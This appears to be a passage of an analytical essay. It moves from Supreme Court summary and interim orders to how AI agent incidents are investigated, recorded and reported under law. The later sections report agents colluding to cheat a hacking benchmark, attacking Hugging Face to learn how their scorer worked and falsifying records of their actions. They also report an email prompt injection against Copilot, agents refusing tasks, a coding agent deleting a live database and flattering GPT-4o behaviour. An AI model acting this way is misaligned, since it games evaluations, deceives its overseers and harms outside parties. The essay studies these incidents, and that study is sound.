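The Pennsylvania court had relied solely on the early deadline. The Supreme Court said it had affirmed only that court's judgment, not its reasoning. A summary ruling binds lower courts only on "the precise issues presented and necessarily decided". Pennsylvania also had a 21-day limit that made signatures much harder to collect, so the ruling did not settle the Maryland case. The lower court had to examine the burden on candidates for itself.

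This is close to the result model. Two factors counted against Pennsylvania's law, and Maryland's law lacked one of them. If the Supreme Court had also adopted the Pennsylvania court's reason, the early deadline might have been enough on its own.

The Supreme Court (1979) applied the same limit in *Illinois State Board of Elections v. Socialist Workers Party*. It had summarily upheld Illinois's requirement of signatures from 5% of voters, but that decision did not settle a new complaint that the rule treated candidates for different offices unequally.

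A summary ruling can also leave its legal basis uncertain. Congressman Larry Pressler challenged the way Congress set its members' pay. The trial court held that he was entitled to sue but that his claim failed. The Supreme Court affirmed without explanation in *Pressler v. Blumenthal* (1978). Justice Rehnquist warned that the Court had not necessarily agreed with the trial court about the claim, because Pressler would also have lost if he had not been entitled to sue.

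Justice Brennan had complained of such ambiguities when the Supreme Court (1976) declined to hear *Colorado Springs Amusements v. Rizzo*. In *Mandel* he said that a lower court should read the earlier appeal papers to check that the constitutional questions were the same, and then make sure that the earlier judgment could not plausibly rest on another ground. This takes work, but it recovers information that the one-line ruling leaves out.

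### The interim orders of 2025

Most of the recent dispute concerns interim orders, which SCOTUSblog's *Welcome to the Interim Docket Blog* defines as decisions about whose position controls between the filing of a lawsuit and its final resolution. For example, if a trial judge blocks a government policy, the government may ask the Supreme Court for a stay, which suspends the judge's order during the appeal. The government has to show that it is likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and that the balance of harms favours granting one.

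An unexplained stay does not show which of the government's arguments persuaded the justices. SCOTUSblog notes that the Trump administration won the vast majority of the 2025 orders on presidential power. In many of these, the Court ruled that the suit was brought in the wrong court or by the wrong party, and did not decide how much power the president has.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two independent agencies while the members' lawsuits continued (*Trump v. Wilcox*). Two months later, in *Trump v. Boyle*, it let him remove members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission as well. The majority said that interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits" but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". It considered the cases alike because the commission exercised executive power in a similar way to one of the earlier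 agencies.

*Wilcox* did explain that the government risked more from an officer who kept exercising power than a wrongly removed officer risked from losing the job, but it barely addressed whether the removals were lawful. Since 1935 a fully reasoned precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had allowed Congress to protect such officials, and the Court had not overruled it. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that *Boyle* rested only on another "under-reasoned" order. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the stay but wanted the Court to take up the legal question at once, because delay could leave lower courts confused about the status of *Humphrey's Executor*.

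In August the justices disagreed too. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had cancelled research grants worth nearly $800 million, and a trial judge had struck down both the cancellations and the guidance behind them. In April, in a case about education grants, the Supreme Court had indicated in a short order that claims for payment under grants belong in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims. The justices voted as follows in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025).

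| Justices | Suspend the ruling on the cancellations? | Suspend the ruling on the guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh | Yes | Yes |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | No | No |

Each half of the result had five votes, but only Barrett agreed with both. Gorsuch, joined by Kavanaugh, wrote that lower courts are "never free to defy" the Court's decisions and that the reasoning in an interim order binds them. He added that this was the third time in weeks that the justices had needed to step in. Chief Justice Roberts thought the ruling on the guidance made this case different from the one in the April order. Jackson complained that half a paragraph of reasoning, written without full briefing or oral argument, now governed a much larger class of disputes.

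Gorsuch had a fair point that the trial judge should not have relied on the dissents from the April order. But four justices, including the Chief Justice, also thought that order did not cover the case, so the trial judge's reading, even if wrong, was hardly defiance.

### Lower courts and the defence of the practice

Gorsuch's principle that reasoning binds doesn't help much when an order gives no reasons. In *National TPS Alliance v. Noem* (2025), a case about deportation protections for Venezuelans, the government argued that an earlier unexplained stay was a sign that it would eventually win. The Ninth Circuit declined to read the stay that way. In October the Supreme Court sided with the government again, saying that the arguments and harms were largely the same as before.

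Litigants face the same problem. Super (2025), in *Where Impoundment Litigation Stands after NIH v. APHA*, describes challengers to spending cuts trying for months to find deep meaning in "cryptic orders". The New Republic's *Trump Has Ignited a Civil War Between the Federal Courts* reports that a dozen federal judges complained to NBC News in interviews about the difficult positions the Court had put them in. A critic quoted by KION, a local broadcaster, called it hubris for the Court to give no analysis and then chastise judges for failing to guess it. No lower court can demand an explanation from the Supreme Court, whereas Texas had to explain how it chose grand jurors.

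The government's defence is that lower courts must follow higher ones. Solicitor General John Sauer argued that emergency orders control "materially identical" requests, and that otherwise there would be a free-for-all in which judges follow their own policy views (Howe, 2025, *Trump administration urges Supreme Court to pause order requiring payment of grants*). This argument is persuasive when the requests really are identical, but a judge can't use it to decide which differences are material.

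Another defence is that somebody has to decide what happens during the years before a final judgment. *Supreme Court Emergency Orders and Trump 2.0* points out that an unlawful policy could do harm in those years, while blocking a lawful one could thwart an elected president for much of his term. Kavanaugh added in the NIH case that refusing a stay also decides what happens in the meantime. Jackson replied that the Court has wide discretion not to intervene. Either way, the need for a quick result in one case does not explain why lower courts should extend that result to others. *Nonsense and Sense About Supreme Court Interim Orders*, which answers many of the Court's critics, treats inadequate explanation as a serious complaint.

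Kavanaugh has also defended brevity by arguing that a hurried opinion could commit the Court too early. This is a good reason to say little, but also a reason to give the order little weight in other cases. If lower courts must follow the result in similar cases, the Court has already committed itself to something that those courts have to guess.

A cautious judge could treat an unexplained stay much as Brennan treated summary rulings. Suppose the government had argued that a policy was lawful, that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court, and that the trial judge's order was too broad. If all three arguments apply at least as strongly to a new request, she should grant a stay, whichever one the justices accepted. If the new order is narrower, the third argument is weaker, and she has to decide for herself whether the other two justify a stay.

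### Predicting the Court in 2026

Federal appeals courts also issue orders without giving reasons. *The Courts of Appeals' Unlawful Injunctions* (Pleters, 2026) describes how the Eighth Circuit halted President Biden's student debt relief in October 2022 with one unsigned sentence that gave no reasons. Three weeks later the court extended the halt, again without addressing the merits. Interim rulings can also have lasting consequences. SCOTUSblog's examples include the Supreme Court's December 2025 decision to let Texas use a new electoral map while a challenge to it continued.

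*The Regrettable Rebirth of Irreparable Harm to the Government* (Yaradi, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had filed 32 emergency applications with the Supreme Court by 31 March 2026. Of the Court's 25 decisions on such matters in 2025, five went against the president, so he won 80%. Lawyers can use this base rate to forecast the next application. But it is a poor guide to how the justices would rule on a typical order against the government, because the administration chooses which defeats to take to the Court and probably picks its better cases.

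A trial judge might also correctly predict that the Supreme Court will side with the government, but the government's winning record is not a legal reason to rule for it. If judges ruled for the government because it usually wins, it would win even more often, and a plaintiff with an unusually strong case would lose because earlier plaintiffs had weaker cases.

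## What recording causes adds and how far it can be trusted

A company can often find out why its own AI agent failed if it kept the right records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies those records. Its approach draws on aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's mistake to supervision and company policy.

### What a company has to keep

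An agent can fail because of how its developer trained or built it, because it overlooked or misread information, or because of something in its surroundings, such as a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. These causes often combine, so Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep records that cover all three.

| Record | What it contains | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
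| Activity logs | Instructions, everything the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions | Did the agent ignore a warning or never see it? |
| System details | Exact model version, settings, a history of changes | Did the failures begin after an update? |
| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, error messages | Did the agent make a mistake, or did a tool give it bad data? |

In 2025, for example, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for its user's or had recognized that they came from elsewhere and followed them anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might prevent the first kind of failure but probably not the second. Copilot's written reasoning could help show which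 failure occurred.

Investigators may also need to rerun an incident, as the company in the two-worlds example could rerun its ten failed inputs. They can do this only if they have the same model version, the same settings and everything the agent read.

Keeping all this conflicts with privacy, because logs contain whatever users typed. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept its business customers' data for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. It had agreed with some customers to store nothing. If a harm is discovered three months later, a log kept for 30 days has already been deleted. The researchers suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as making financial decisions.

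Even a developer with full records may not find the cause. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem.

### Cause fields in three databases

Public databases contain few of these records, but some have fields for causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a taxonomy called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which the AI Incident Database hosts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer collection of 487 events and vulnerabilities involving AI agents, and compares the collection's fields with those of older databases.

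| | AI Incident Database, failure taxonomy | OECD monitor | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of failure | No required field for how an agent failed | Who or what acted, what set the event off, the agent's autonomy and tools, any safeguard it got past |
| Consequences | In separate taxonomies | Type and severity of harm, who was affected, where | Whether anyone suffered real harm |
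| Doubt | Each cause is "known" or "potential" | No required field for doubt about a cause | Unknown facts stay marked as unknown, and disputed roles carry a flag |

The fields are less complete than they appear in the table. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies to all of its entries. The registry's curators could not analyse the field for whether safeguards had worked because they found too little information.

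A label can also be too broad to help with a forecast. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes involving the same kind of self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the software misidentified a stop sign. Both crashes could be classified as "distribution shift", meaning that conditions differed from those in training. That label would leave out the stop sign error, which a city would want to know about when deciding where to allow the vehicles.

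The registry's most useful field may be the one that records how an event became public. Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records (38%). These included 179 of the 202 accidents and attacks in ordinary use, but only 5 of the 285 weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated. If researchers published twice as many such findings and everything else stayed the same, the share of records with real harm would fall from 38% to 24%, even though no agent had become safer.

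The same field helps readers avoid an unsupported causal claim. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues warn that this does not show that autonomy causes harm, because the two groups reached the registry in different ways, with researchers' demonstrations making up a much larger share of one group than of the other.

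Recorded causes show what a safety test leaves out. The registry contains 92 accidents that involved no attacker, such as a coding agent reportedly deleting a company's live database. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases, and found that every case involves an attacker. A good score on InjecAgent is therefore little reassurance about accidents that involve no attacker. A plain count of incidents would not have revealed this gap.

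### From logs to labels

Someone with access to full logs can assign causes more carefully. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* with models that did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. They wanted to know whether something other than a lack of skill had lowered the scores.

The researchers removed incomplete logs and read a sample by hand. Some agents had declined to take key steps, calling them too dangerous. The researchers then searched all the logs for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed refusals that used different words. So they wrote a rubric, a set of rules for assigning labels. It distinguished agents that made a serious attempt, objected but made progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused throughout. A language model applied the rubric to each log.

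The next step was to compare the model's labels with a person's. A common measure of success is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged refusals that were real and recall is the share of real refusals that the model flagged. On 400 logs, F1 was 0.998, and the model chose the right one of the four labels 99.0% of the time.

Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so a single researcher supplied the human labels. For harder judgements, such as how harmful an answer is, Dubois and colleagues recommend several readers, who will often disagree. They also revised their rubric after seeing the results and checked the new labels against the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues advise validating a rubric on logs that nobody has used to refine it, because a rubric can come to fit the cases its writer has seen.

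The revision grouped agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable with those that avoided the task. This makes sense when every exercise has a solution, but on a benchmark with impossible tasks, the same rule would label an honest report that a task is impossible as a refusal.

Even when a model is highly accurate, most of its flags can be wrong if the behaviour is rare. Suppose one log in 1,000 contains a certain kind of sabotage, and a model labels 99% of logs correctly, whether or not they contain it. In 100,000 logs it would flag 99 of the 100 real cases and 999 innocent ones, so only 9% of its flags would be right. People can check 1,098 flagged logs by hand, which is why Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators looking for rare dangers to worry more about missed cases than about false flags.

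### From labels to causes

Once the labels are reliable, evaluators can compare them with outcomes. They could do this, for example, with a label for runs in which an agent keeps repeating a command that has already failed.

| | Agent repeats itself | Agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 20 of 100 fail | 80 of 400 fail |
| Hard tasks | 320 of 400 fail | 80 of 100 fail |
| All tasks | 340 of 500 fail (68%) | 160 of 500 fail (32%) |

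Overall, agents that repeat themselves are 2.1 times as likely to fail as agents that don't. But both groups fail 20% of the time on easy tasks and 80% of the time on hard ones. Task difficulty explains the whole association, just as stone size explained the apparent advantage of one kidney-stone treatment. Stopping the repetition might therefore not reduce failures.

Evaluators who adjust for difficulty may still miss other differences, so Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. Evaluators could choose half of all runs at random, interrupt any repetition in them, and compare failure rates between the two halves. To test whether refusals lowered a score, they could rerun the refused tasks, half with the original request and half with one that the model accepts. They need the reruns with the original request because some agents would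 succeed on a second attempt anyway.

### What the investigation of the Hugging Face attack found

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is one entry in a count of incidents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to establish why it happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 logs, including the agents' written reasoning.

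OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately ended up exchanging messages. Within hours they could produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

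This changes which future situations look risky.

| Future situation | If the aim was to steal answers | If the aim was to understand the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have the answers but expect a check on their method | Little reason to attack | The same reason as in July |
| An outside company stores details of the grading but no answers | Little reason to attack | A likely target |
| An outside company stores the answers, and agents know that only the answer counts | A likely target | Little reason to attack |

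A developer who thought the agents had the first aim would secure the answers and expect that to remove the danger. One who thought they had the second would look for impossible tasks and hidden checks, which also occur outside benchmarks. For example, a coding agent may have to satisfy an automatic review whose rules it cannot see. The agents' expectations are what matter, since Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up the check on methods, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

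Agents most often joined the attack to learn about the scorer, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary with the same title as the full report. Some agents also wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared equipment and passwords. Protecting answers would therefore remove part of the motive.

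The evidence comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. The logs were also too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had given a malicious change a harmless description. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected any.

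I still find their conclusion about the main aim credible, because it also fits what the agents did. The agents already had answers, and for more than a day before the attack, most of their messages were about how to make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI provided the computing for this analysis free. It was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per log. Few incidents in a public database will receive that much attention.

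### Agreement between coders and errors on death certificates

If two people assign a cause to the same incident, they may disagree. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is how often they agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder blames an attacker's hidden instructions for 10% of incidents. By chance alone they would agree on 82% (0.1² + 0.9²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

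Kumar and colleagues do not report such a figure. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the two judgements were not independent. They flagged 113 records where it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. Of the records where they judged that it had, 33% involved real harm. Resolving every disputed case one way or the other would put that share between 27% and 42%.

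Definitions can matter even more than disagreements. Under a strict definition, 20% or more of the agents in the Hugging Face logs counted as interested in falsifying the records of their actions, compared with around 50% under looser definitions.

Two coders can also agree and both be wrong. In medicine, an autopsy can test the cause of death that a doctor recorded. Roulson, Benbow and Hasleton reviewed such comparisons in 2005 and concluded that at least a third of death certificates were probably incorrect. In 2003 Shojania and colleagues found that, in a typical series of autopsies, doctors had missed the main disease or the primary cause of death in 23.5% of cases. Doctors tend to request autopsies for puzzling deaths, so that figure overstates the error rate for all deaths. Shojania's team estimated that a modern American hospital would find such errors in about 24% of autopsies if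 it autopsied 5% of its dead, but in about 8% if it autopsied all of them.

Errors on individual death certificates may partly cancel out in a national total if doctors miss heart disease in some patients and wrongly record it in others, but not if doctors favour one familiar diagnosis. Incident coders may similarly tend to blame whichever kind of AI failure is in the news.

### Hindsight and the point where the search stops

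Investigators usually know the outcome of an incident, and that knowledge can affect how they judge the actions that led to it. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. Some read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, but the descriptions were otherwise identical. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

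Someone who reads an agent's log after a disaster may see warning signs that also occur in hundreds of harmless runs. Having readers review a mix of logs from disasters and harmless runs, without knowing the outcomes, would show how well those signs distinguish the two. As a related precaution, Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the automatic labels and the researchers' expected results from human readers.

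A chain of causes also has no natural end. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop when they reach something familiar or fixable. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack could stop at the impossible tasks, at the shared software through which agents exchanged messages, or at the training that made the agents so persistent. Removing the impossible tasks would make the next test much safer if they were enough to explain the attack, but if training was responsible, similar behaviour could appear in quite different work.

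OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave training out of the investigation. There is some reason to think training mattered. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, which the impossible tasks of July cannot explain. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

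The most direct test would be to run the same agents again with only solvable tasks, which could separate one cause from another. But OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not question it. This precaution was sensible, but it also prevents a rerun.

### What companies must report by law

Four sets of rules cover serious AI incidents in the European Union, California and New York. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions and deadlines in three of them, and Ezell and colleagues discuss the fourth, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

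| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What a company must report about causes | What need not become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Final since July 2025, voluntary | The chain of events and a root-cause analysis, as far as possible | The analysis, which goes to regulators |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | A likely causal link to the system, followed by an investigation | The report and the investigation |
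| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A short description and why the incident qualifies | Individual reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | An incident under California's definition | Individual reports |

The Code is the only one of the four that spells out a root-cause analysis. It covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models who choose to sign it. The final text keeps the third draft's requirement, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, to describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them. It does not prescribe a method, so two companies could stop searching for causes at quite different points.

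Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious harms. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before the end of 2027.

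California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state exempts these reports from its public records law and is to publish anonymous yearly summaries from 2027. The summaries may show how many incidents companies reported without giving enough detail for outsiders to judge what caused any of them.

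The Hugging Face attack shows that a company may need to know the cause of an incident before it can tell whether it must report it. Nobody died or was injured, so the most relevant part of California's definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. That part applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to produce it. The agents falsified some records of their actions, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI.

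Legal consequences can also influence which cause a company records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that a system meant to help people learn from accidents works badly if those who report expect a fine. A company that expects one has a reason to blame a faulty benchmark or a careless customer rather than its own training methods. Wijk and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers acknowledge that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

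Few reporting systems in other industries serve both purposes. American aviation partly separates them. Alongside the compulsory accident reports, the Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes through which pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others can report what went wrong.
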